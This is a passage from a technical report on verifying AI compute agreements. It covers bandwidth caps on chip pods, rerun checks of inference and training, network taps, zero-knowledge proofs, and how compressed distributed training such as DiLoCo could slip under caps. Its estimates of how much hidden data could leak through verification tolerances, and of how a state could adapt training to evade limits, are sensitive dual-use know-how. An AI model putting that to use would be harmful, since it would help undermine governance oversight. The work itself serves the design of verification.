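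### When a rerun gives a slightly different result

Two runs of the same program can give different results even when the operator is honest, because chips round their results and the order of addition can change. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of requests the chip handles together.

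In inference, a tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks and so affect every later token. Cankaya argues that the prover can solve this by recording the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the model and how many requests it processed together, and that this wouldn't slow its work. A program could then reproduce the original rounding even on different hardware. Cankaya has shown this for a model with 4 billion weights, using software not yet optimized for speed. Speed could be a serious obstacle, because an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that emulating AI chips is around 10,000 times less efficient than using them. Rerunning the work on the same type of chip avoids the need for emulation.

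If the verifier has to tolerate small differences instead, some information can be hidden in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this amount at about 0.1 bits per token with the best current checks. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens per second, this adds up to 40 Mb/s in the worst case, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. A cap of 1 Mb/s on each pod of 128 chips would let the same data centre send about 1,560 Mb/s. So even an imperfect content check allows much less data to leak out of the data centre than a cap alone, although it does not slow communication inside the building.

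Training poses a different problem, because errors accumulate from step to step. Shavit therefore compares checkpoints that are only a limited number of steps apart and accepts a small distance between the original and the rerun. Honest provers will fail if this tolerance is too small, but forgery becomes easier as it grows. Exact repetition would avoid this tradeoff, and some evidence suggests it is practical. Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure, and they cite experiments in which hardware noise was small compared with the signs of cheating. No one has yet shown that the whole procedure can withstand a state determined to evade it.

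### Keeping code and weights secret

A cap doesn't require the prover to disclose anything about its work, but a content check requires it to bring weights, code and customers' data into a room with machines that its rival helped to choose. In Cankaya's design, this information never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, and the verifier receives only hashes and verdicts. The prover monitors every outgoing signal through its own splitter. It also retransmits the signal on its own equipment, which removes anything hidden in the timing or the light itself.

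This still leaves small leaks. A malicious device could deliberately make the clusters disagree, and whether a verdict appears is one bit of information. The parties would therefore agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Cankaya thinks that even a few leaked bits could matter, and that every additional auditing environment is another place where something can go wrong.

The prover must also keep prompts and answers that it might otherwise delete, including medical records or government secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them costs only about 0.01% as much as the inference, but some AI companies promise certain customers that they will retain nothing. The parties could limit storage to a few days or let large customers keep their own records. Short storage periods would protect privacy better, but the verifier could not recheck old records with better tests.

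### Tapping the links of a training cluster

The cost of taps depends on where they are installed. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a pod of 256 H100s serving users produces less than 1 Gb/s of outside traffic, even though the usual format wraps each token in about 250 bytes of text. A data centre with 200,000 chips would produce about 600 Gb/s. If the real figure were a hundred times higher, the parts for the taps would still cost about $885,000, in a facility worth about $9 billion.

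Traffic volumes are much larger inside a training cluster. The links between one pod of 256 chips and the other pods can carry 204.8 Tb/s in both directions combined. Recording all of it would fill about 25 one-terabyte drives every second. The verifier can only take samples, so Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. The prover would not know which link was being recorded. Even a small part of a gradient is distinctive enough to compare with a rerun of the declared step, provided the prover labels it with the job, step and layer.

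| Where the taps are | What they record | Estimated cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | prompts, answers, other data going in and out | under 0.01% |
| Links to storage | which weights and data the chips load, when they save checkpoints | under 1% |
| Links between pods | random samples of gradients | about 0.2% |
| Optical links inside a pod | random samples of activations and gradients | up to 1.5% |

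The table omits many of the fastest links because they are copper, which a glass splitter cannot tap. To make tapping them possible, manufacturers would have to modify their switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects this to take at least a year before production could start. This gap in coverage is growing as manufacturers connect more chips by copper. Google's pods, which can contain more than 9,000 chips, use optical links, but these are also hard to tap. A whole frontier training run could take place inside one pod without using the links between pods.

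Encryption is another obstacle. Normally the prover can save the keys and decrypt the recorded traffic later, but some new Nvidia systems hide the keys even from the data centre's owner. Splitters also take some of the light from each link. Cankaya expects even a small loss of light to measurably increase the failure rate across a large cluster, and a single failed link can interrupt a training run.

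*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, reports measurements from a prototype that used a server with 32 processor cores to hash traffic from a 400 Gb/s link. The server kept up when the data came in frames (the units that Ethernet sends) of 1,500 bytes or more, but not with frames of 512 bytes or fewer. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors, levelled off at about 162 Gb/s. A separate server for each link might be acceptable at the edge of a data centre, but Amodo Design considers this unlikely to be acceptable for a verification system with more than 10,000 links.

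The fastest methods in these tests also use a secret key, which makes it harder for the prover to forge a hash. But in Cankaya's design the prover has to recompute every hash, so it would need the key too. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with frames of 9,000 bytes. Specialised circuits should do better. Cankaya estimates that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could apply a standard hash without a key at 400 Gb/s. Amodo Design plans to test such chips next, but considers it more important for the parties to define exactly which bytes to hash, so that the prover can reproduce them later. The same message can be split into packets differently each time it is sent, and a single changed byte produces a completely different hash.

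### Runs across several data centres

These designs mostly treat a training run as happening in one place. For training, Cankaya thinks the monitored boundary may have to enclose the whole cluster. If a run spans several data centres, the verifier has to monitor each one and match their records. Traffic between sites at least passes through the edge of each site, where it is easier to record than traffic inside a cluster.

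Low-communication training could even make the verifier's work easier. In DiLoCo, the verifier could choose one site and one round, rerun the inner steps and compare the result with the pseudo-gradient that the site sent. For Covenant-72B, this would mean repeating about 20 minutes of work on a server with eight chips. The site would have to save its training data, as well as the weights and optimiser state from the start of the round. If it compresses updates with error feedback, it would also have to save whatever it had left out of earlier updates.

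Systems that do not wait for every site complicate this. In Decoupled DiLoCo, the merged weights depend on which updates arrived in time, so the transcript must also record which ones did. A site outside the agreement is a greater problem, because the verifier could record its updates as they arrive at a monitored data centre but could not rerun the work that produced them. The parties would probably have to forbid such contributions or extend the inspections to every site in the run.

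### Proofs without an auditing environment

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to rerun the work in a shared facility. The prover uses cryptography to show that a particular computation produced a particular result, without revealing the weights or other secret inputs. The verifier only checks the proof, which takes much less work than producing it.

This is beginning to look possible for inference. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a forward pass over 2,048 tokens in a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests were false. However, such proofs use whole numbers and do not reproduce AI chips' rounding, so the proved result can differ slightly from the original. Standard systems also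 reveal the model's architecture.

Cryptographic proofs of training are much further from practical use. In 2023, Shavit judged cryptographic methods too inefficient for large runs, and the newer results that Cankaya cites concern inference. Proof times in zkLLM grow roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that held for Llama 3.1 405B, a proof for 2,048 tokens would take about 75 minutes. One training step covers about 16 million tokens, so proving its forward pass would take one A100 more than a year. The backward pass, which requires about twice as much arithmetic, would add to that. For now, verifiers have to check large training runs by recomputation.

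## How much today's training pipelines depend on fast links

Calculations of what training requires are easier to judge when compared with what real runs have used, but leading developers now publish little about this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, is still one of the most detailed descriptions of a very large run.

### The layout of Llama 3.1 405B

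Meta trained on up to 16,384 H100s, with eight in each server. It assigned each kind of parallelism to the slowest links that the method could tolerate. Eight-way tensor parallelism stayed inside a server, on NVLink. A 16-stage pipeline ran across servers, so 128 chips held one copy of the model. Meta put data parallelism, which connected 128 such copies, on the outermost links because the chips can fetch weights and combine gradients while they compute. To train on very long texts, Meta later reduced the number of copies to eight and split each text across 16 groups of chips.

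Each of Meta's chips had a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) network link. All 3,072 chips in a block could use their links at full speed at once. The network between blocks had only a seventh of the capacity needed for this, and Meta arranged the work to keep traffic within blocks.

In the main phase, the chips reached 41% of their theoretical peak, counting only the arithmetic that the model itself requires (model FLOP utilisation). Utilisation was 43% with half as many chips and 38% with very long texts. Meta attributes the drop from 43% to 41% to a smaller batch per copy of the model. It kept the total batch at about 16 million tokens, so doubling the number of copies halved the text each one processed per step.

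Meta doesn't give traffic volumes, but they can be roughly estimated from the layout. Each copy of the model processed about 131,000 tokens per step. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives the model's dimensions as 126 layers and 16,384 numbers per token, so the activations for one layer take up 4.3 GB at two bytes per number. In an all-reduce of this size among eight chips, each chip sends 7.5 GB. Each layer requires four of these all-reduces, and each chip works on about eight layers. For data parallelism, each chip sends the gradients for its 3.2 billion weights at four bytes each, which Meta chose for numerical stability, and then the updated weights, at two bytes each if they are in the usual 16-bit format.

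| Kind of parallelism | Sent by each chip per step | Link, one way | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 237 GB | NVLink, 450 GB/s | 0.53 s |
| Pipeline | 1 GB or more | network, 50 GB/s | 0.02 s or more |
| Data | 19 GB | network, 50 GB/s | 0.38 s |

A group of 128 chips therefore sends about 2.4 TB per step, or 390 GB/s. This is three times Scher and Thiergart's estimate, because they assumed two bytes per weight and a central server.

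Even so, the exchange between copies would take only about 6% of a 6.2-second step at full speed. The network has to be fast because this traffic comes in bursts, but it has capacity to spare. Meta's run confirms this, since it reached 41% utilisation despite the sevenfold reduction in bandwidth between blocks. Similarly, Google's PaLM run, which *MLSYSIM* (2026) uses to test a model of training performance, reached 46.2% on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two pods connected only by the ordinary data-centre network.

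The links also have to be reliable. Over 54 days, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, 35 of them due to network switches or cables.

### The US limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth

For a year, the US government restricted exports of AI chips partly according to how fast they could exchange data. In October 2022, BIS, the agency that administers US export controls, created a category of advanced chips that needed a licence for sale to China, and said it would refuse most applications (BIS, 2022). According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the category covered chips that exceeded a threshold for processing speed and could exchange 600 GB/s or more with other chips, counting both directions. Nvidia could therefore keep selling fast processors to China as long as their links were slower than that.

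The H800 was such a chip. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on hardware by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes it as an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s (450 to 200 GB/s each way). Nvidia also slowed the chip's very high-precision arithmetic, which matters little for training language models. These changes did not affect the network between servers. DeepSeek gave each server eight 400 Gb/s network cards, one per chip, so each chip had the same network speed as Meta's.

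DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 of these chips. It used a 16-stage pipeline and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates that without further measures the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek made several changes to avoid this:

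- It used no tensor parallelism in training, since that is the method that loads NVLink most heavily. To fit the model into memory without it, the chips recomputed some activations instead of storing them.
- It restricted the router so that each token's experts were on at most four servers. A token crossed the network once per server, and NVLink carried it to the right chips from there.
- It wrote a new pipeline schedule, DualPipe, which feeds batches in from both ends. While a chip computes on one batch, it exchanges data for another. The chips have to hold two copies of the weights they work on.
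- It sent activations to the experts in 8-bit form, which halved that part of the traffic.
- It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication.

DeepSeek also developed a number format that preserved more accuracy in 8 bits than the standard ones, but the idea failed because converting to and from the format could have added 50 to 100% to the time of the exchanges.

The finished system processed 273 billion tokens a day, with each step taking 19.9 seconds. At that rate, training on the model's 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, slightly more than the system would use in 54 days. DeepSeek reports a utilisation of 43.7%, or 38.9% excluding the half of the attention calculation that the model does not need.

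These figures look as good as Meta's but are not directly comparable. DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chip can in theory process twice as fast, but measured utilisation against the 16-bit peak. No one has published a run of the same model on H100s, so the slowdown from the slower links is unknown, though it was probably small. Even with Llama's layout, which relies much more on NVLink, each step would have taken at most 11% longer on H800s, because tensor-parallel traffic would have taken 1.2 seconds per step instead of 0.53.

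DeepSeek's success shows that a skilled developer can cope with losing slightly more than half the bandwidth of the links inside a server, but it is weak evidence about caps on traffic between pods. Each H800 still had 200 GB/s each way, 1.6 million times what Scher and Thiergart would allow a whole pod. The rule also slowed only the links inside servers, so DeepSeek could shift work to the network between them. A pod cap would leave the links inside a pod alone and restrict the network between pods, and that traffic would have no other route. Meta's network, where bandwidth drops sevenfold between blocks, is a closer parallel, though its restriction is still very mild by comparison.

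In October 2023, BIS dropped the bandwidth threshold and instead controlled chips by their total processing performance and performance density, which is performance per unit of chip area. The new rule covered the H800. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, BIS explained that chips below the old thresholds "were still useful for training advanced AI". An official added that the density threshold was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to get similar performance. BIS (2023) says it had consulted its technical advisory committees extensively about the new thresholds.

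The change shows that a limit of hundreds of gigabytes per second per chip does not prevent training, as one would expect from the traffic calculated for Llama. It does not show that much lower limits would fail, and the threshold was far higher than those in the verification proposals. Even the 2022 rule's second, much less strict category started at 150 GB/s, according to a summary by Berkeley Lab.

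### Why mixture-of-experts models need fast links

DeepSeek needed so much engineering partly because it was training a mixture-of-experts model, a design that reduces computation much more than communication. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that training takes 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and about ten times as many, 2,448 billion, for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet DeepSeek-V3's full gradient is larger, with 671 billion entries to Llama's 405 billion. If both models process the same amount of text between exchanges, DeepSeek-V3 has to send 1.7 times as much data in about a tenth of the computing time, so it needs about 16 times as much bandwidth for data parallelism, relative to its computation.

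The experts add traffic of their own. In DeepSeek-V3, each token is represented by 7,168 numbers, which travel to the experts at one byte each and return at two bytes each. With up to four servers per token and 58 layers that contain experts, this comes to

7,168 × (1 + 2) × 4 × 58 ≈ 5 MB

per token in the forward pass, and about as much again in the backward pass. Each chip's share of the work was about 1,540 tokens per second, so the network carried up to 15 GB/s per chip, day and night. DeepSeek counts on 40 GB/s from each network card in practice. Had the router been free to use all eight servers, the traffic could have reached 31 GB/s, which leaves little room for bursts or for anything else.

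A developer has to keep all the experts of a layer within a group of chips connected by fast links. DeepSeek's groups of 64 chips would fit inside a pod of 128, so a cap on traffic leaving the pod would not affect traffic within them. But spreading a layer's experts over several capped pods would be infeasible, because each token would require megabytes of traffic, compared with the 17 bits it takes up as text.

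Serving such a model requires fast links too. DeepSeek calculates that with experts spread over chips on a 400 Gb/s network, DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user. On a rack of 72 chips with 900 GB/s each way, the theoretical limit is about 1,200. Both figures ignore most other delays. The proposed caps avoid this problem by not limiting the links inside a pod.

### How far fast links can take ordinary training

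If even the fastest available links limited training, a modest cap on link speed might be enough to hold back the largest runs. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates the run size at which those links start to limit training. It models a three-month run that combines data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, and searches for the layout that wastes the least time at each size.

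Their analysis starts from the total traffic each method generates per step. N is the number of weights, b the batch size in tokens, L the number of layer blocks, and d and f the two widths of a layer. The last column gives the number of parts each method splits the work into.

| Method | Numbers sent per step, whole cluster | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2N(D − 1) | D copies |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2bd(P − 1) | P stages |
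| Tensor parallelism | about 8bL√(dfT) | T slices |

Traffic from data parallelism grows in proportion to the number of model copies, traffic from pipeline parallelism in proportion to the number of stages, and traffic from tensor parallelism with the square root of the number of slices. The best way to grow a cluster is therefore to increase all three together. In the simplest version of the problem, the number of slices should grow with the square root of the number of chips, and the numbers of copies and stages should each grow with the fourth root.

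Adding copies only helps if there is enough text for them to process in each step. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but the benefit eventually runs out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an earlier formula for the improvement from one step:

improvement = maximum / (1 + b₀/b)

When the batch b is much smaller than b₀, doubling it nearly doubles the improvement from each step, so a developer can take about half as many steps. At b = b₀, called the critical batch size, a step achieves half the maximum improvement, and doubling the batch raises this only to two thirds. The critical batch size increases as the model gets better, because the remaining errors are harder to detect in a small sample. Consistent with this, Meta began Llama's training with batches of 4 million tokens and doubled the batch size twice during training.

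Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that with H100 servers on an ordinary fast network, utilisation starts to fall noticeably, with chips dropping below 80% of the speed one chip can sustain by itself, when a training run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That was about a hundred times the size of the largest run at the time, and at the growth rate they cite, frontier runs would reach it around the end of 2027. If every link were as fast as NVLink, the limit would rise to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

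Delay sets a limit that more bandwidth can't remove. Each block of layers requires two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to pass on the result. With 100 blocks, a training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds however many chips are used, so a three-month run can have at most about 2.2 billion steps. With batches of 4 million tokens and 20 training tokens per weight, the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

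These limits depend heavily on the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of a run's computation. Earlier work by DeepSeek suggests something closer to the cube root, which would raise the first limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic, and stress that their simpler formulas may be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. They also ignore hardware failures, which would lower the limits.

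Under these formulas, the largest dense run that can still use its chips efficiently grows with the fourth power of network bandwidth, so halving bandwidth would make that run 16 times smaller, or about 10²⁷ FLOP. Much larger runs may therefore have no spare network capacity, even though Meta's network had some in 2024. However, the formula for this limit only describes very large clusters. For a hundredfold cut in bandwidth it gives 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single server could do in about a day, so it cannot predict the effect of a strict cap. It also assumes that the chips exchange gradients after every step, as in ordinary training.

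### Runs across several data centres

Developers rarely publish the speed of the links between their sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports one of the few public measurements, from a test across the United States in which ordinary data parallelism was too slow to use.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also tested adding chips at distant sites for part of a run. Adding 25% more chips made ordinary training take 7% longer overall, because moving data took more time than the extra computing power saved. Only a fourfold increase in chips clearly shortened ordinary training.

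The team had reserved no network capacity for these tests. Its simulations indicate how much ordinary training of a model with 5 billion weights would need to keep the chips busy 95% of the time:

| Time to compute a step | Two sites | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 113 Gb/s | 198 Gb/s |
| 5 seconds | 23 Gb/s | 40 Gb/s |

Going from two sites to eight raises the bandwidth requirement by about three quarters, in line with the formula for the ring method. Longer training steps reduce it almost in proportion.

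Optical fibre can carry far more than this. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over long-distance fibre, which carries many separate signals at once on different wavelengths of light. Over 1,000 km, one wavelength transmits about 52 billion 16-bit values per second, or 830 Gb/s. If Meta had split Llama's training between two sites that far apart, each site could have added up its own gradients and sent the total to the other. Sending this total at 16 bits per value would take 7.8 seconds over one wavelength, slightly longer than a training step. Ten wavelengths would cut this to 0.8 seconds and make each step at most 13% longer. Meta used 32 bits per value, so it would need twenty wavelengths to match that time. The distance itself adds only about 5 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel through 1,000 km of fibre.

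A state or company with its own fibre could thus run an ordinary training pipeline across a few large sites with few software changes. This makes Epoch AI's sketch of a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites plausible as far as the network is concerned. Limiting the size of individual data centres would therefore not substitute for limiting traffic between them.

Reddy mainly asked how far one could relax the usual standards for such links when they carry DiLoCo-type updates. Most of the gain in capacity came from sending fewer bits per value. On a tiny test model with 22,000 weights, using 5 bits per value raised the final loss by only about 0.4%, and one wavelength could carry three times as many values as at 16 bits. The model also tolerated missing 2% of the exchanges, but designing the link to allow this added only 6% more capacity. A language model with 70 million weights tolerated 1 bit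 per value early in training. Reddy concludes that the true requirement is between 1 and 5 bits.

Errors in the scale factors were much more harmful. In Reddy's format, 32 values share one scale factor, and corrupting one in a million of the bits that encode these factors ended the language model's training. These results all come from simulations on very small models, but they suggest that sending fewer bits per value can let a link carry several times as many values. That gain is far too small to offset a cap of 1 Mb/s, which is 830,000 times slower than a single wavelength.

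### Half, a hundredth and a millionth of the usual bandwidth

The Llama layout allows a rough estimate of how a cap would affect a pipeline that hasn't been adapted to it. Suppose each pod has 128 chips holding one copy of the model, and the cap slows only the links between pods. Each chip still has to send 19 GB per step. At half the usual speed of 50 GB/s, this takes about 0.75 seconds. At a hundredth of the usual speed (0.5 GB/s), it takes 38 seconds, and at a millionth (50 KB/s), about 4.4 days.

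| Speed between pods | Exchange | Whole step | One trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (50 GB/s per chip) | 0.38 s | 6.2 s | 4.3 days |
| Half | 0.75 s | 6.2–6.6 s | 4.3–4.5 days |
| A hundredth | 38 s | 38–44 s | 26–30 days |
| A millionth | 4.4 days | 4.4 days | about 710 years |

Where the table gives a range, the lower figure assumes that the chips keep computing during the exchange, and the higher figure assumes that they wait for it to finish. With links at half speed, Meta might not have noticed the slowdown. At a hundredth of the speed, the run would take six or seven times as long, a serious delay but one that a patient state could accept. At a millionth, it would take about 60,000 times as long.

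A mixture-of-experts model would slow down more if its experts were on different sides of the slow links. The byte count above implies that DeepSeek-V3's expert traffic would just fit within the computation time at half the link speed. DeepSeek estimates that communication takes as long as computation, in which case the run could take up to twice as long at half speed. The two estimates imply a slowdown of roughly 40 to 100 times at a hundredth of the speed, and 400,000 to a million times at a millionth.

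A millionth of a pod's usual capacity is about 51 Mb/s, so Scher and Thiergart's cap of 1 Mb/s is even stricter. Under that cap, one step of the unmodified pipeline would take more than seven months.

However, a government set on breaking an agreement would modify its pipeline. With the compression and the 30 inner steps of Covenant-72B, a pod of this kind would send about 480 Mb/s on average. At a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, or 512 Gb/s per pod, the links would hardly delay training. At a millionth of the usual bandwidth, the run would take about nine times as long instead of 60,000 times, if the method works with so many copies. At 1 Mb/s, it would still take about 480 times as long.

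## Whether one limit can stop training and still allow inference

A workable cap must be high enough to allow legitimate inference traffic and low enough to cripple a training run that uses the best available compression. In 2024, a cap of 1 Mb/s per pod barely met both conditions. The range of workable caps has since narrowed, because chips now generate text much faster, which raises the minimum, and trainers have learned to send less data, which lowers the maximum.

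### A prototype on four chips

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin compared the traffic of training and inference on real hardware. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. An ordinary Ethernet link of 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) joined the servers. They ran three kinds of work:

- **Ordinary training.** They trained Llama 3.1 8B further for 400 steps, and then a small mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion weights. The servers split the weights between them, which adds to the traffic.
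- **Inference.** Llama 2 70B answered questions in up to 1,024 tokens, Stable Diffusion XL generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and Wan2.2 generated videos of about five seconds.
- **Low-communication training.** They trained Llama 3.1 8B again, using DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps.

Both ordinary training runs averaged 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 KB/s, at least 200,000 times less. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 MB/s, peaking near 700 KB/s. Video generation produced less traffic than image generation because each video takes so long to compute.

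DiLoCo reduced the total traffic of a run from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The servers exchanged no data most of the time, then exchanged it in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s. These bursts triggered the alert that Sarbakysh and Moskvin had set for traffic above 1 MB/s.

The experiment confirms that ordinary training and light inference look completely different on a network, but it reveals much less about busy inference. In the comparison of text and images, the servers received only one request every two seconds, a tiny load by commercial standards. Text answers were about 500 words long, and images took up about 1.4 MB each. Nvidia's figures for a newer chip, the B200, put Stable Diffusion XL at about two images per second per chip, so 72 of them would send roughly 210 MB/s in the same format. Sarbakysh and Moskvin write that their tests ease the concern about images and video, but that holds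 only for pods that generate very few images.

The researchers acknowledge most of the other limitations. Their models fit on one or two chips, whereas commercial services spread large models over dozens. They did not use the caching that such services rely on, and they did not test research experiments or uses outside AI, such as weather simulation. They also chose their thresholds largely by looking at graphs of the results. Separately, the measurements came from software under the prover's control.

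### An alert on bursts and a cap on volume

The successful detection of DiLoCo is weak evidence of whether a cap would stop it. The alert responded to short bursts, which are very conspicuous in the original form of DiLoCo. Streaming DiLoCo, which spreads the same data more evenly over time, would have much lower peaks. A limit meant to work against different algorithms should therefore restrict total volume as well as peaks.

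Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend a second alert for this purpose, set at 2 GB per hour, and consider it more reliable than the first. That averages 0.56 MB/s (4.4 Mb/s), so it is stricter than the first for steady traffic. A server that generated images for a full hour at the peak rate in their test would send 2.5 GB and trigger the alert.

A hard cap limits both peaks and volume, because a link that carries at most 1 MB/s can't carry more than 3.6 GB in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that such a cap would keep forbidden runs from finishing in a reasonable time. A rough check using their totals supports this for ordinary training but not for DiLoCo, at least with a model as small as theirs. Ordinary training sent 10 TB at about 2 GB/s, which takes less than an hour and a half. At 1 MB/s, the same data would take almost four months. The 100 GB of the DiLoCo run would take only 28 hours.

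### How much a cap would slow a large run

The delay for a large model depends on how long one exchange takes compared with the computing between exchanges:

slowdown = exchange time / (H × step time)

This assumes the chips keep computing while they exchange data. If they wait instead, the slowdown is higher by one. A result below one means the cap causes no delay.

Scher and Thiergart allow for 100-fold compression and 100 inner steps. Under those assumptions, a pod training Llama 3.1 405B computes for 620 seconds between exchanges but needs 64,800 seconds (18 hours) to send its update at 1 Mb/s, so the run takes about 105 times as long. A trainer who managed 150-fold compression and 500 inner steps would send 5.4 GB every 3,100 seconds of computing. Each exchange would take 12 hours, and the run would take about 14 times as long. Under a cap of 1 MB/s, which is eight times higher, the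 same exchange would take an hour and a half, and the run would take 1.7 times as long.

| Limit on each pod | Data per day | 73-fold compression, H = 30 | 100-fold, H = 100 | 150-fold, H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb/s | 10.8 GB | 480 times | 105 times | 14 times |
| 2 GB per hour | 48 GB | 107 times | 24 times | 3 times |
| 1 MB/s | 86 GB | 60 times | 13 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 Gb/s | 10.8 TB | no delay | no delay | no delay |

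The cap stops the most efficient of these runs if it is 1 Mb/s but not if it is 1 MB/s, a difference that is easy to overlook in print.

Only the first of the three combinations has worked in a large run. The Covenant-72B run used it, with at most 20 copies of a model less than a fifth the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Its compression is usually reported as 146-fold, relative to 32-bit values. Relative to the 16-bit gradients in this calculation, it is 73-fold.

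The combination in the last column is unproven at this size. It would need twice the compression of Covenant-72B and almost 17 times as many inner steps, and nobody has published a large run with either. Researchers have tried 500 inner steps on small models, with mixed results. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart reviewed, a model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse with 125 inner steps than with ordinary training, and worse still with 500. But larger models seem to tolerate long intervals better, and a government might accept a somewhat worse model. A verifier would therefore be unwise to rule this combination out for the lifetime of an agreement.

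How much delay is enough? Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula from earlier work for the longest run worth starting. If a run takes too long, a rival can start later with better chips, better algorithms and more money, and still finish first. The maximum length in years is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Under a strict agreement that slowed hardware progress to 6% a year, algorithmic progress to 50% and spending growth to 3%, it would be about two years.

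By this standard, a run that normally takes three months stops being worthwhile once a cap slows it about eightfold. The hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want leaves a large margin. A 14-fold slowdown would stretch the run to three and a half years, which is still enough but leaves little room for further advances. A 1.7-fold slowdown would add only about two months. But the formula applies to a developer in a race. A government that expected no one else to make progress could reasonably wait longer.

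Faster chips do not help a trainer much once the cap limits training speed. They shorten the steps but not the exchanges. At 16 million tokens per step, a trillion tokens require 62,500 steps, or 625 exchanges if there is one every 100 inner steps. At 18 hours each, the exchanges take about 15 months on any hardware. A trainer can finish sooner only by making the exchanges smaller or less frequent, so the effect of a cap depends far more on progress in algorithms than on progress in chips.

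### What low bandwidth would cost

Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also built a simulator that calculates how bandwidth affects the cost of training. It models a developer who trains over the internet at many sites, each too small to require registration under a proposed treaty. It then searches for the cheapest hardware that can complete a run of a given size within about two years.

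The simulator multiplies the arithmetic that the chips could do by several efficiency factors. The factor for infrequent exchanges is 1 − α log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion weights. Exchanging every 500 steps would therefore waste about 13% of the computation. Compression wastes another 1%, an estimate based on Covenant-72B. The largest loss usually comes from copies of the model drifting apart, which leaves 15% to 90% of the computation useful in the runs that Rahman modelled.

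For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the size of Llama 3.1 405B's training, the simulator gives these hardware costs:

| Bandwidth per site | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mb/s | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mb/s | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | $2.79 billion |

Reducing bandwidth from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s little more than doubles the cost of the run. Reducing it further to 10 Mb/s makes the run 91 times as expensive, with most of that increase coming between 30 and 10 Mb/s. If these figures are roughly right, a limit of 100 Mb/s is almost useless against a state, while one below 10 Mb/s is a serious obstacle. Both 1 Mb/s and 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s) are below the lowest bandwidth in the table.

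The overhead does not carry over directly to capped pods. Rahman's sites are much smaller than the proposed pods, so the developer needs more copies of the model and loses more computation to drift. A pod of 72 or 128 chips would need to work with fewer other pods, but it would produce updates faster and reach the cap sooner.

The figures are also extrapolations. Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The figure for 10 Mb/s also depends on compressing activations between sites, which Rahman describes as especially uncertain. Such estimates can quickly go out of date. The simulator originally assumed 16-fold compression, and Rahman raised this to 150-fold after the results of a single run, Covenant-72B.

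Rahman thinks bandwidth caps are a poor countermeasure because a government can't stop the owners of hidden sites from buying fast internet connections. This objection applies to undeclared chips. In a declared data centre that inspectors can enter, the verifier controls the link, and the steep rise in cost at low bandwidth is a reason to use a cap.

### How much text current hardware produces

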